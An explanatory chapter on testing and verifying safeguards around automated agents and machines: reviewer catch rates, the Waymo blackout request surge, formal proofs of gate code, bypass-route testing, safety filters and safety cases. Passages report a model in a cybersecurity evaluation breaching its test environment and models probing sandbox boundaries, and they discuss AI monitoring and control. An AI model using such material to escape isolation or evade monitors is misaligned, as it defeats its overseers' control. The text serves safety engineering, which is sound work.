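Even early in a session, the testers in Anthropic's test let through about five in six dangerous commands, so breaks alone wouldn't have fixed the reviews. Breaks are much more likely to help a reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous commands at first and only 40% by the afternoon.

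### When every system asks at once

A reviewer who performs well on single cases can still fail when many arrive together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars, and each asks a remote operator for 30 seconds of help every two hours. That makes 500 requests an hour, or 15,000 seconds of work, which keeps about 4 operators busy on average, so 10 operators would seem to be plenty.

Now suppose something makes every car request help within the same five minutes. The cars need 30,000 seconds of help in 300 seconds, so the company would need 100 operators to keep up. Its 10 operators can answer 20 requests a minute, so they take 50 minutes to clear the queue, and the last car waits about 45 minutes.

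The shop could face the same problem if a courier lost a lorryload of mugs and hundreds of customers asked for large refunds on the same morning. Unlike a car in the middle of a junction, those refunds could wait until the next day.

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion.

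Waymo (2026) told the California regulator in a filing that some signals failed as early as noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, about two per car. Several reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars and said that more than 1,500 cars had stalled. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

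The delays still did harm. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders. A 2024 state law requires such hotlines to connect callers to a human operator within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026.

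Outsiders can't fully check Waymo's staffing, because all seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, refused to disclose how often remote assistants step in. But Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each of the 829 cars in the blackout had needed 30 seconds of help every three minutes, they would have kept 138 assistants busy. The three-minute interval is a guess, based on the fact that a car in a blacked-out district soon reaches another dark signal. Network delay mattered much less, with a median of a quarter of a second or less each way.

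Stalled cars can also create more work for the assistants. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to free particular cars first. An assistant who handles each request separately may not know which cars those are.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". That is fair, but the cars' fallback also contributed, because they stood still at the junction while waiting for an answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale, and they became a source of danger once there were more cars.

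Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests. It can also mark an area as being without power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. The policy therefore handles more crossings alone. Whether this makes them less safe depends on how often the assistants used to answer "no" and how often they were right, and Waymo's accounts include neither figure. Assistants can be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

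### A test procedure

An operator can test whether a review works without waiting for an accident. The shop could test its supervisors as follows, again with invented figures.

Before testing supervisors, the shop should decide what share of harmful actions they need to catch. For small losses, the review-value formula gives the lowest catch rate that justifies the cost of review. An $80 refund that the gate has flagged is worth reviewing even if supervisors catch only 2% of harmful refunds, but for an unflagged refund they would have to catch about 78%. For irreversible actions, the amount of harm the shop can tolerate is a better guide. If supervisors receive 25 harmful deletion requests a year and the shop can tolerate 10 wrongful deletions, they must catch at least 60%.

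Next, the shop plants harmful requests among the real ones, using software to ensure that approving a planted request has no effect. These requests are best modeled on real incidents and the worst effects in the action inventory. Some planted requests should be harmless but look suspicious, because otherwise a supervisor who refuses everything would get a perfect score. Planted requests must also be rare. If one request in five is harmful, supervisors will be more alert than usual, and the test will overstate how well they normally perform.

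Supervisors should know that planted cases exist, but not when to expect them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people start to work towards whatever it measures. If the scores affect pay, supervisors will learn to spot planted cases, which is a different skill from spotting harmful ones. Scoring the review process as a whole reduces that risk.

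The shop then compares catch rates by workload and by time into the shift. With 30 harmful cases in each condition and a required rate of 60%, the results might be:

| Condition | Caught | Plausible range (95%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 requests an hour, first hour | 27 of 30 | 73–98% | Keep the review |
| 20 requests an hour, third hour | 24 of 30 | 61–92% | Keep the review |
| 60 requests an hour, first hour | 21 of 30 | 51–85% | Test further |
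| 60 requests an hour, third hour | 12 of 30 | 23–59% | Withdraw the review |

The rule is to keep a review if the whole range is above the required rate, withdraw it if the whole range is below, and otherwise collect more cases. If one request in 100 is a planted harmful one, this test takes 12,000 reviews, nearly all of which the supervisors would do anyway. The supervisors caught 84 of the 120 planted cases, and that overall average of 70% would have hidden the problem.

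For the robot arm, the test should measure the time from the start of a hazard until the arm is in a safe condition. It should count only correct responses, since freezing the arm is the wrong response if it has pinned somebody's hand. The slow responses matter more to the designer than the average. If 19 out of 20 operators stop the arm within 2.5 seconds and it must not travel more than 10 centimetres in that time, its speed limit should be slightly below 4 centimetres a second, to allow for braking.

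A fleet operator also needs to rehearse a surge in requests for help from its cars. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Koopman recommends mock disaster drills with city officials. One drill could simulate a traffic light outage across a district and measure how long the last car waits for an answer. If that is longer than a car can safely stand in a junction, the company has to reduce the number of requests, add staff, or give the cars a fallback that moves them out of the junction before they wait.

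Supervisors practice after the first measurement, so that the shop can tell whether the practice helps. They might handle some refund requests from start to finish without the agent, and review each planted case soon after they miss it. A second round of planted cases then shows whether the catch rate has risen. If it hasn't, more of the same training is unlikely to help.

If a review is withdrawn, the action still needs some other safeguard. In the example, the shop could first try capping the queue at 20 requests an hour, because the same supervisors met the requirement at that pace. If it can't, it has to give the decision to a machine check, slow the action down or remove it from the agent's powers. It should also take the review out of its safety documents, so that nobody designs another part of the system assuming that a person will catch the mistake.

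The result applies only to the conditions of the test. A new version of the agent may make rarer or more convincing mistakes, and a redesigned request screen may hide a fact that supervisors relied on, so the shop should repeat the test after either change.

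## Verifying the constraint layer

Planted cases show how often supervisors catch a harmful action. For the automatic part of the constraint layer, engineers can sometimes go further and prove that a whole class of mistakes is impossible. But a proof about the refund gate's code is no help if a script can pay customers without going through the gate. Five questions need separate answers:

1. Does the code implement the rule?
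2. Does every action pass through it?
3. Does the layer's model match the world?
4. Does the layer finish in time?
5. Is the fallback safe?

### Proving that code implements a rule

Suppose the shop's rule is that a customer's refunds never exceed £50 a month, and a programmer writes the check as "allow if the amount is at most 50". Tests with a £20 refund and a £70 refund to a new customer both give the right result. An SMT solver can search for the mistake directly, by looking for values that satisfy

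amount > 0, 0 ≤ total ≤ 50, amount ≤ 50, total + amount > 50

where "total" is what the customer has already received this month. It finds, for example, a total of £40 and a new refund of £20. If the programmer corrects the check to total + amount ≤ 50, the conditions contradict each other. The solver then reports that no solution exists, which proves the rule for every pair of values, including those nobody thought to test.

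The proof assumes that amount > 0. If nothing else in the system enforces this, a "refund" of −£30 would lower a total of £40 to £10 and make room for another £40 of refunds. Programmers call such a condition a *precondition*, and they call what the code must guarantee when it holds a *postcondition*.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) automates most of this process. A language model writes the check as a Python function with preconditions and postconditions. The system asks the user about ambiguities, runs tests, and passes the function to the program verifier Nagini. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the code.

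VeriGuard stopped every attack on the Agent Security Bench benchmark with each of the four language models used to run the agent. This doesn't show that the proofs helped, because asking a language model to judge each action also stopped every attack. In a test that added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before the verification step was added. Agents did finish more tasks with VeriGuard than with the language-model judge, 63.3% against 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

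A second benchmark tested rules about which users may do what on the web. With GPT-4o, about 9% of the cases that VeriGuard blocked were harmless, and it let through 1% of the forbidden ones. Verified code can make such errors because a language model writes the conditions and, during operation, extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text, and the proof covers neither step. Miculicich and colleagues say users must check for themselves that the conditions express what they want.

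Proof assistants such as Lean suit more general claims. A small trusted program checks every step of a proof that somebody has written. Sankar and colleagues proved a theorem for LeanGuard that covers every set of rules in its language and every possible history, so a shop can change its rules without proving the engine correct again. Lean checks the proofs when a developer builds the software, so checking them adds no delay to a refund. Lean lets programmers leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", so a script rejects any theorem that depends on such a gap. Sankar and colleagues also replayed their recorded runs and reproduced all 7,720 of the gate's decisions.

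Mondl and colleagues describe Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, as formally verified too. Amazon's engineers prove properties of a Lean model of Cedar, then compare the production code with the model on large numbers of random inputs. The link between the model and the running code therefore depends on testing. As with LeanGuard, the proofs don't cover the translation of the company's written policy into rules. They also don't cover the separate code that tracks earlier refunds.

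### Looking for a way round the gate

To find out whether every refund passes through the gate, the shop can work backwards from the money:

1. List every credential, program and network route that can make the payment service pay out.
2. Try each route from the agent's own environment, with the agent's permissions, using a harmless request such as a refund of one penny to a test account.
3. Compare the logs. Every payment in the payment service's log should match one approval in the gate's log.
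4. Break the gate on purpose. Stop its process, disconnect its database and send it a malformed record, and check each time that no refund goes out.

The third step can continue for as long as the shop is open, and an unmatched payment reveals a route that nobody listed. The fourth step, which engineers call *fault injection*, tests whether the gate *fails closed*, meaning that it refuses a call when an error occurs. Mondl and colleagues built their software to do this, but a gate designed to fail closed can still contain one error handler that lets calls through. The multi-link filter for the robot arm would fail this test, because it executes the policy's original command when its limits conflict.

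Isolation needs the same tests as a gate. *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that a breach during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In this kind of evaluation, a model looks for weaknesses in computer systems, so if the test environment has a route to the outside, the model may well find it before the engineers do. A network diagram with no internet connection shows the intended design, and engineers have to attack the network to check that it is actually isolated.

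OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what each model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter isolates the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test these barriers by trying to reach the internet, break out, or contact agents on the other side of a boundary. In August, OpenAI kept a significant number of workloads paused until it could move them to environments that met its new security standard.

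Having models attack the boundary automates the second step above, and it seems a large improvement on trusting the configuration. If none of them gets through, that is evidence only about the models that tried, so OpenAI has to repeat the test with each stronger model. Multiplying the failure rates of several layers also overstates how much protection they give together. Three layers that each fail once in 100 cases will all fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. If an administrator's mistake that happens once in 1,000 cases can open all three, the combined failure rate is at least one in 1,000.

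### What a safe-set proof establishes

For a moving machine, the main thing to prove is that it never leaves its safe set. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car whose policy never brakes. The car approaches an obstacle at 6 metres per second from 8 metres away, and it can brake at 5 metres per second squared.

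As in the earlier car example, the safe set contains every state in which the remaining distance d is at least the stopping distance, v²/10 metres. The filter leaves the policy alone until d = v²/10, which is 3.6 metres at this speed, and then brakes fully. The proof has five steps:

1. The car starts in the safe set, because 8 is more than 3.6.
2. No state in the safe set is a collision, because d is never negative there.
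3. Distance and speed change continuously, so the car can leave the set only by crossing its edge.
4. At the edge, the filter brakes fully. The distance to the obstacle then shrinks at v metres a second, and the stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, so the spare distance stays at zero and doesn't become negative.
5. The car therefore never crosses the edge, whatever its policy commands.

The fourth step is an instance of a theorem Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. The theorem requires only that the machine can't move outwards at any point on the edge of the set. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it remains valid when engineers retrain or replace the policy.

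The proof is valid only if the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4, its stopping distance shrinks more slowly than its distance to the obstacle, and the fourth step of the proof fails. The filter still starts to brake 3.6 metres from the obstacle, but the car now needs 4.5 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 2.7 metres per second.

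A *robust* proof replaces each such number with the worst value the engineer allows for. With braking of at least 4, the filter would step in at 4.5 metres, which extends the guarantee to wet roads but not to ice. The proof also assumes that the filter acts continuously, that the sensors measure distance and speed exactly, and that the obstacle is where the filter places it. Hess and colleagues state the last two assumptions explicitly.

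### Comparing the model with the world

Engineers find these worst values by measuring, but the worst value measured is not a safe limit. Suppose 999 test measurements of the arm's distance to an object have errors of up to 4 centimetres. If the next measurement comes from the same conditions, any of the 1,000 is equally likely to have the largest error, so the next one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error above 4 centimetres. The arm checks 72,000 commands an hour, so the error would exceed 4 centimetres about 72 times an hour. The engineer therefore has to add a margin, preferably one with a physical basis, such as the lowest friction the floor can have while the cart is allowed to run.

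The layer can also test its model during operation. Each time it sends a command to the motors, it predicts where the hand will be 50 milliseconds later and compares this with the measured position. If the difference is larger than the proof allows, an assumption has failed, and the layer should slow or stop the arm even when no obstacle is near. Hess and colleagues report that guidance on safety standards for AI recommends such monitoring, with a switch to a backup when conditions differ from those assumed in development.

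Comparing the robot hand's predicted and actual motion detects weak motors and unexpected loads, but not an object that the cameras miss, because the hand moves as predicted until it hits the object. Testing for missed objects requires a second source of information about where objects are. For example, engineers can put objects in known positions and count how often the perception software fails to report one.

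### Deadlines and fallbacks

Even the filter's slowest answer must meet the deadline. If 99% of answers arrive within 2 milliseconds and nobody has measured the rest, the arm receives 720 answers an hour with unknown delays. Engineers can limit the number of steps the solver takes, or add a *watchdog*, a separate timer that triggers the fallback if no answer arrives by the deadline. They should test both remedies with the processor fully loaded and the camera images arriving late.

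Manual stop commands also need a measured response time. OpenAI can stop a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). This is quick for a training run that lasts weeks, but an agent that makes one tool call a second could make up to 35 more calls in that time. A manual stop therefore can't replace a gate on individual actions.

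The engineer should test the fallback from the worst states in which the monitor might trigger it. Stopping an empty arm from half speed shows little about stopping it at full speed with its heaviest load, at the shortest distance the filter permits. The engineer should then repeat the tests with each component switched off in turn. For the shop, the equivalent test covers a day when the gate holds 200 refunds and no supervisor is at work, and checks whether the agent truthfully tells customers that their refunds are waiting.

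### Proofs about the policy itself

Tools can also prove things about a neural network directly. Take a tiny network that receives one number x between 0 and 1 and has two hidden units:

a = max(0, 2x − 1), b = max(0, 1 − 2x), speed = a + b

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method calculates the range of each value in the network. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that the speed lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the claim because the method ignores the fact that a and b are never both positive. The tool therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is at most 0.5, then a is 0 and the speed is at most 1. If x is at least 0.5, then b is 0 and the speed is again at most 1, which proves the claim.

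Real tools use tighter bounds and choose where to split more cleverly, because each hidden unit of this type can be on or off, and 300 of them have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools that competed on 25 sets of problems. A tool earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for a wrong one. A bug in a verifier can produce a false proof.

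Of two of the benchmarks, the one with the much larger network asks much narrower questions. ACAS Xu is a set of small networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid another. Each has 5 inputs and 300 hidden units, and tools can prove statements about large regions of its inputs, for example that it never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 138 million parameters, and its benchmark covers questions such as whether small changes to the pixels of one particular image can change its label.

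Most of the competition's problems concern a single output, but a policy's safety depends on a sequence of outputs. Two of the tools, CORA and NNV, can also verify a network in a closed loop with a model of the machine. CORA can check whether a network that drives a car keeps a safe distance over a set period. It computes a set containing every state the car could reach after one step, then uses that set as the input to the next step, and so on. The computed set is usually somewhat larger than the true one. If each step enlarged the set by 5%, an initial uncertainty of 1 millimetre would grow to 13 centimetres over 100 steps, which take the arm five seconds. The proof may then fail even though the policy is safe.

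OpenVLA, the robot policy mentioned at the start, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as VGG-16. Specifying what to prove may be a bigger obstacle than size. To prove that such a policy never hits a hand, an engineer would need a formula that describes every image containing a hand, and nobody has one. NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction that works on larger networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

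The external layer avoids most of these difficulties. An engineer can read all 583 lines of LeanGuard's rules, and the car's filter is a single inequality. The difficulties return when the layer contains a large vision model or the machine has too many moving parts. Hess and colleagues warn that certifying a safe set can then take as much effort as validating the original controller. The effort may still be worthwhile, because a proof about the policy's own parameters stops applying whenever training changes them.

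### What a clean test shows

Where no proof is available, engineers have to rely on counting failures. Suppose the arm completes n independent runs without touching anyone. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n. At 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than that:

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
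|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

If a run takes a minute, a 1% failure rate means about one contact every 100 minutes, so 300 clean runs are far too few to justify letting people work beside the arm.

After a single failure, the engineer needs about 470 runs, rather than 300, to support the same 1% limit. The engineer can fix the fault and repeat the test, as long as the count restarts at zero and the report lists every attempt. A team that repeats a 300-run test until it gets no failures can eventually pass with a dangerous arm.

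The runs also have to be independent. If the 300 runs consist of 10 arrangements of the table repeated 30 times each, and an arrangement that works once always works, the engineer has tested only 10 cases, and the upper limit is 26%.

Small trials can show that a safeguard helps without showing that it is safe. The real arm made contact in 11 of 16 runs without the multi-link filter and in 3 of 16 with it. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time, so the case for installing the filter is fairly clear. But 3 of 16 is compatible with a true contact rate anywhere from about 4% to 46%, so a buyer would still know almost nothing about how often the arm will hit something.

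For rare harms, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. To show that driverless cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive them about 300 million miles without one. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take six years, and the software would change many times in that period. Hess and colleagues cite published estimates that are also in the hundreds of millions of miles.

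A proof reduces this burden because engineers can test its assumptions. If it establishes that the car stops in time whenever the car can brake at 4 m/s² and its distance error is below half a metre, engineers can measure braking and distance errors on every trip instead of waiting for crashes. They still have to look hard for rare conditions that break those limits, such as black ice, but they can create those conditions on a test track.

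### When old evidence expires

A change to the system can invalidate some of the evidence and leave the rest intact. If the shop replaces its language model, the proof about its rule engine still holds, but the measured rates of misses and false blocks no longer apply because the new model proposes different actions. If the shop adds a voucher tool, its list of routes to the money is out of date even though the gate's code hasn't changed.

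New users can increase the number of harmful actions that get through, even if the software stays the same. The shop's gate lets through 5 of 20 harmful refunds a month. If fraudsters discover the shop and the 20 rises to 100, the same gate lets 25 through. Its miss rate will probably rise as well, because fraudsters repeat whatever works.

The evidence also depends on task length, which people easily overlook. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unwanted action at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one is about 1%, but over 10,000 steps it is 63%. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored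 limited access. It recommends that evaluations match the mix and length of tasks in real use.

After a change, the shop should check whether each piece of evidence depended on what changed. If the old arm policy had 300 clean runs and the new one has had 30, only the 30 count unless the engineer can show that the two policies behave alike. Those 30 runs support an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate.

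### The argument an assessor should receive

In established industries, much of this work falls under *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on a control system doing its job correctly. Hess and colleagues relate safety filters to the main standards. IEC 61508, the general standard, recommends formal methods, especially where the required reliability is high. ISO 26262 covers faults in road vehicles, while ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, as when a camera works as designed but doesn't recognise a person in an unusual costume.

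These standards require a demonstration that the risk is acceptably low. Hess and colleagues express the risk as a product, which for the arm might look like this, with invented figures:

| Factor | Without a filter |
|---|---|
| Dangerous movements | 2 an hour |
| Chance that a person is in the way | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that nothing stops the movement in time | 1 |
| Chance that the blow causes severe injury | 1 in 50 |

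The product is 0.0004 severe injuries an hour, or one every 2,500 hours. If the acceptable rate is one every 10 million hours and the other factors stay the same, the filter may fail in at most 1 of every 4,000 dangerous situations. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 12,000 staged situations without a failure.

In theory, a proven filter reduces the third factor to zero. Hess and colleagues call this an idealisation, because it requires complete knowledge of the disturbances and exact measurements. The 1 in 4,000 is therefore the allowance for broken assumptions, and perception errors can easily exceed it. In Agarwal's tests, the vision-language model misnamed the hazard in 6 of 624 runs, nearly 40 times that rate. Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing and certification work, but leave open how much. A filter also doesn't identify the hazards or decide where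 the machine may operate, so engineers have to do both before they can prove anything useful.

The usual way to present all this is a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define one as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The structure lets an assessor attack each claim separately. For the packing arm, part of the case might be:

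| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's code implements the distance rule | A machine-checked proof, and hand-written test cases | A hazard that the rule leaves out |
| Every motor command passes through the filter | Attempts on every route, and matching logs | A maintenance port that nobody listed |
| Distances and braking stay within the proof's limits | Measurements in the worst permitted conditions | A person the cameras don't detect |
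| The filter finishes within 50 milliseconds | A limit on solver steps, and tests of the watchdog | A new camera with larger images |
| The fallback leaves people safe | Stops from the edge of the safe set, with parts disabled | A hand already pinned when the arm stops |

The last column is the most useful to an assessor, who can look for a maintenance port or pin a dummy hand. An assessor has much less to test when a case lists only favourable evidence.

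OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extends the idea to systems still in training. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of model misbehaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

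During a training run, the policy changes at every update, so evidence about its behaviour starts to go out of date as soon as it is collected. A safety case for the run therefore has to rely mostly on the parts that training doesn't alter, such as isolation, monitoring and the means of stopping the run. OpenAI takes this approach in its November account of its safeguards, relying more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment.

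It also matters who assesses the case. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse permission to fly. In the process OpenAI describes, its own Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports a later proposal in which the company asks all leading developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would be the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Common thresholds would let outsiders compare developers' cases if someone other than the developer can repeat the measurements.
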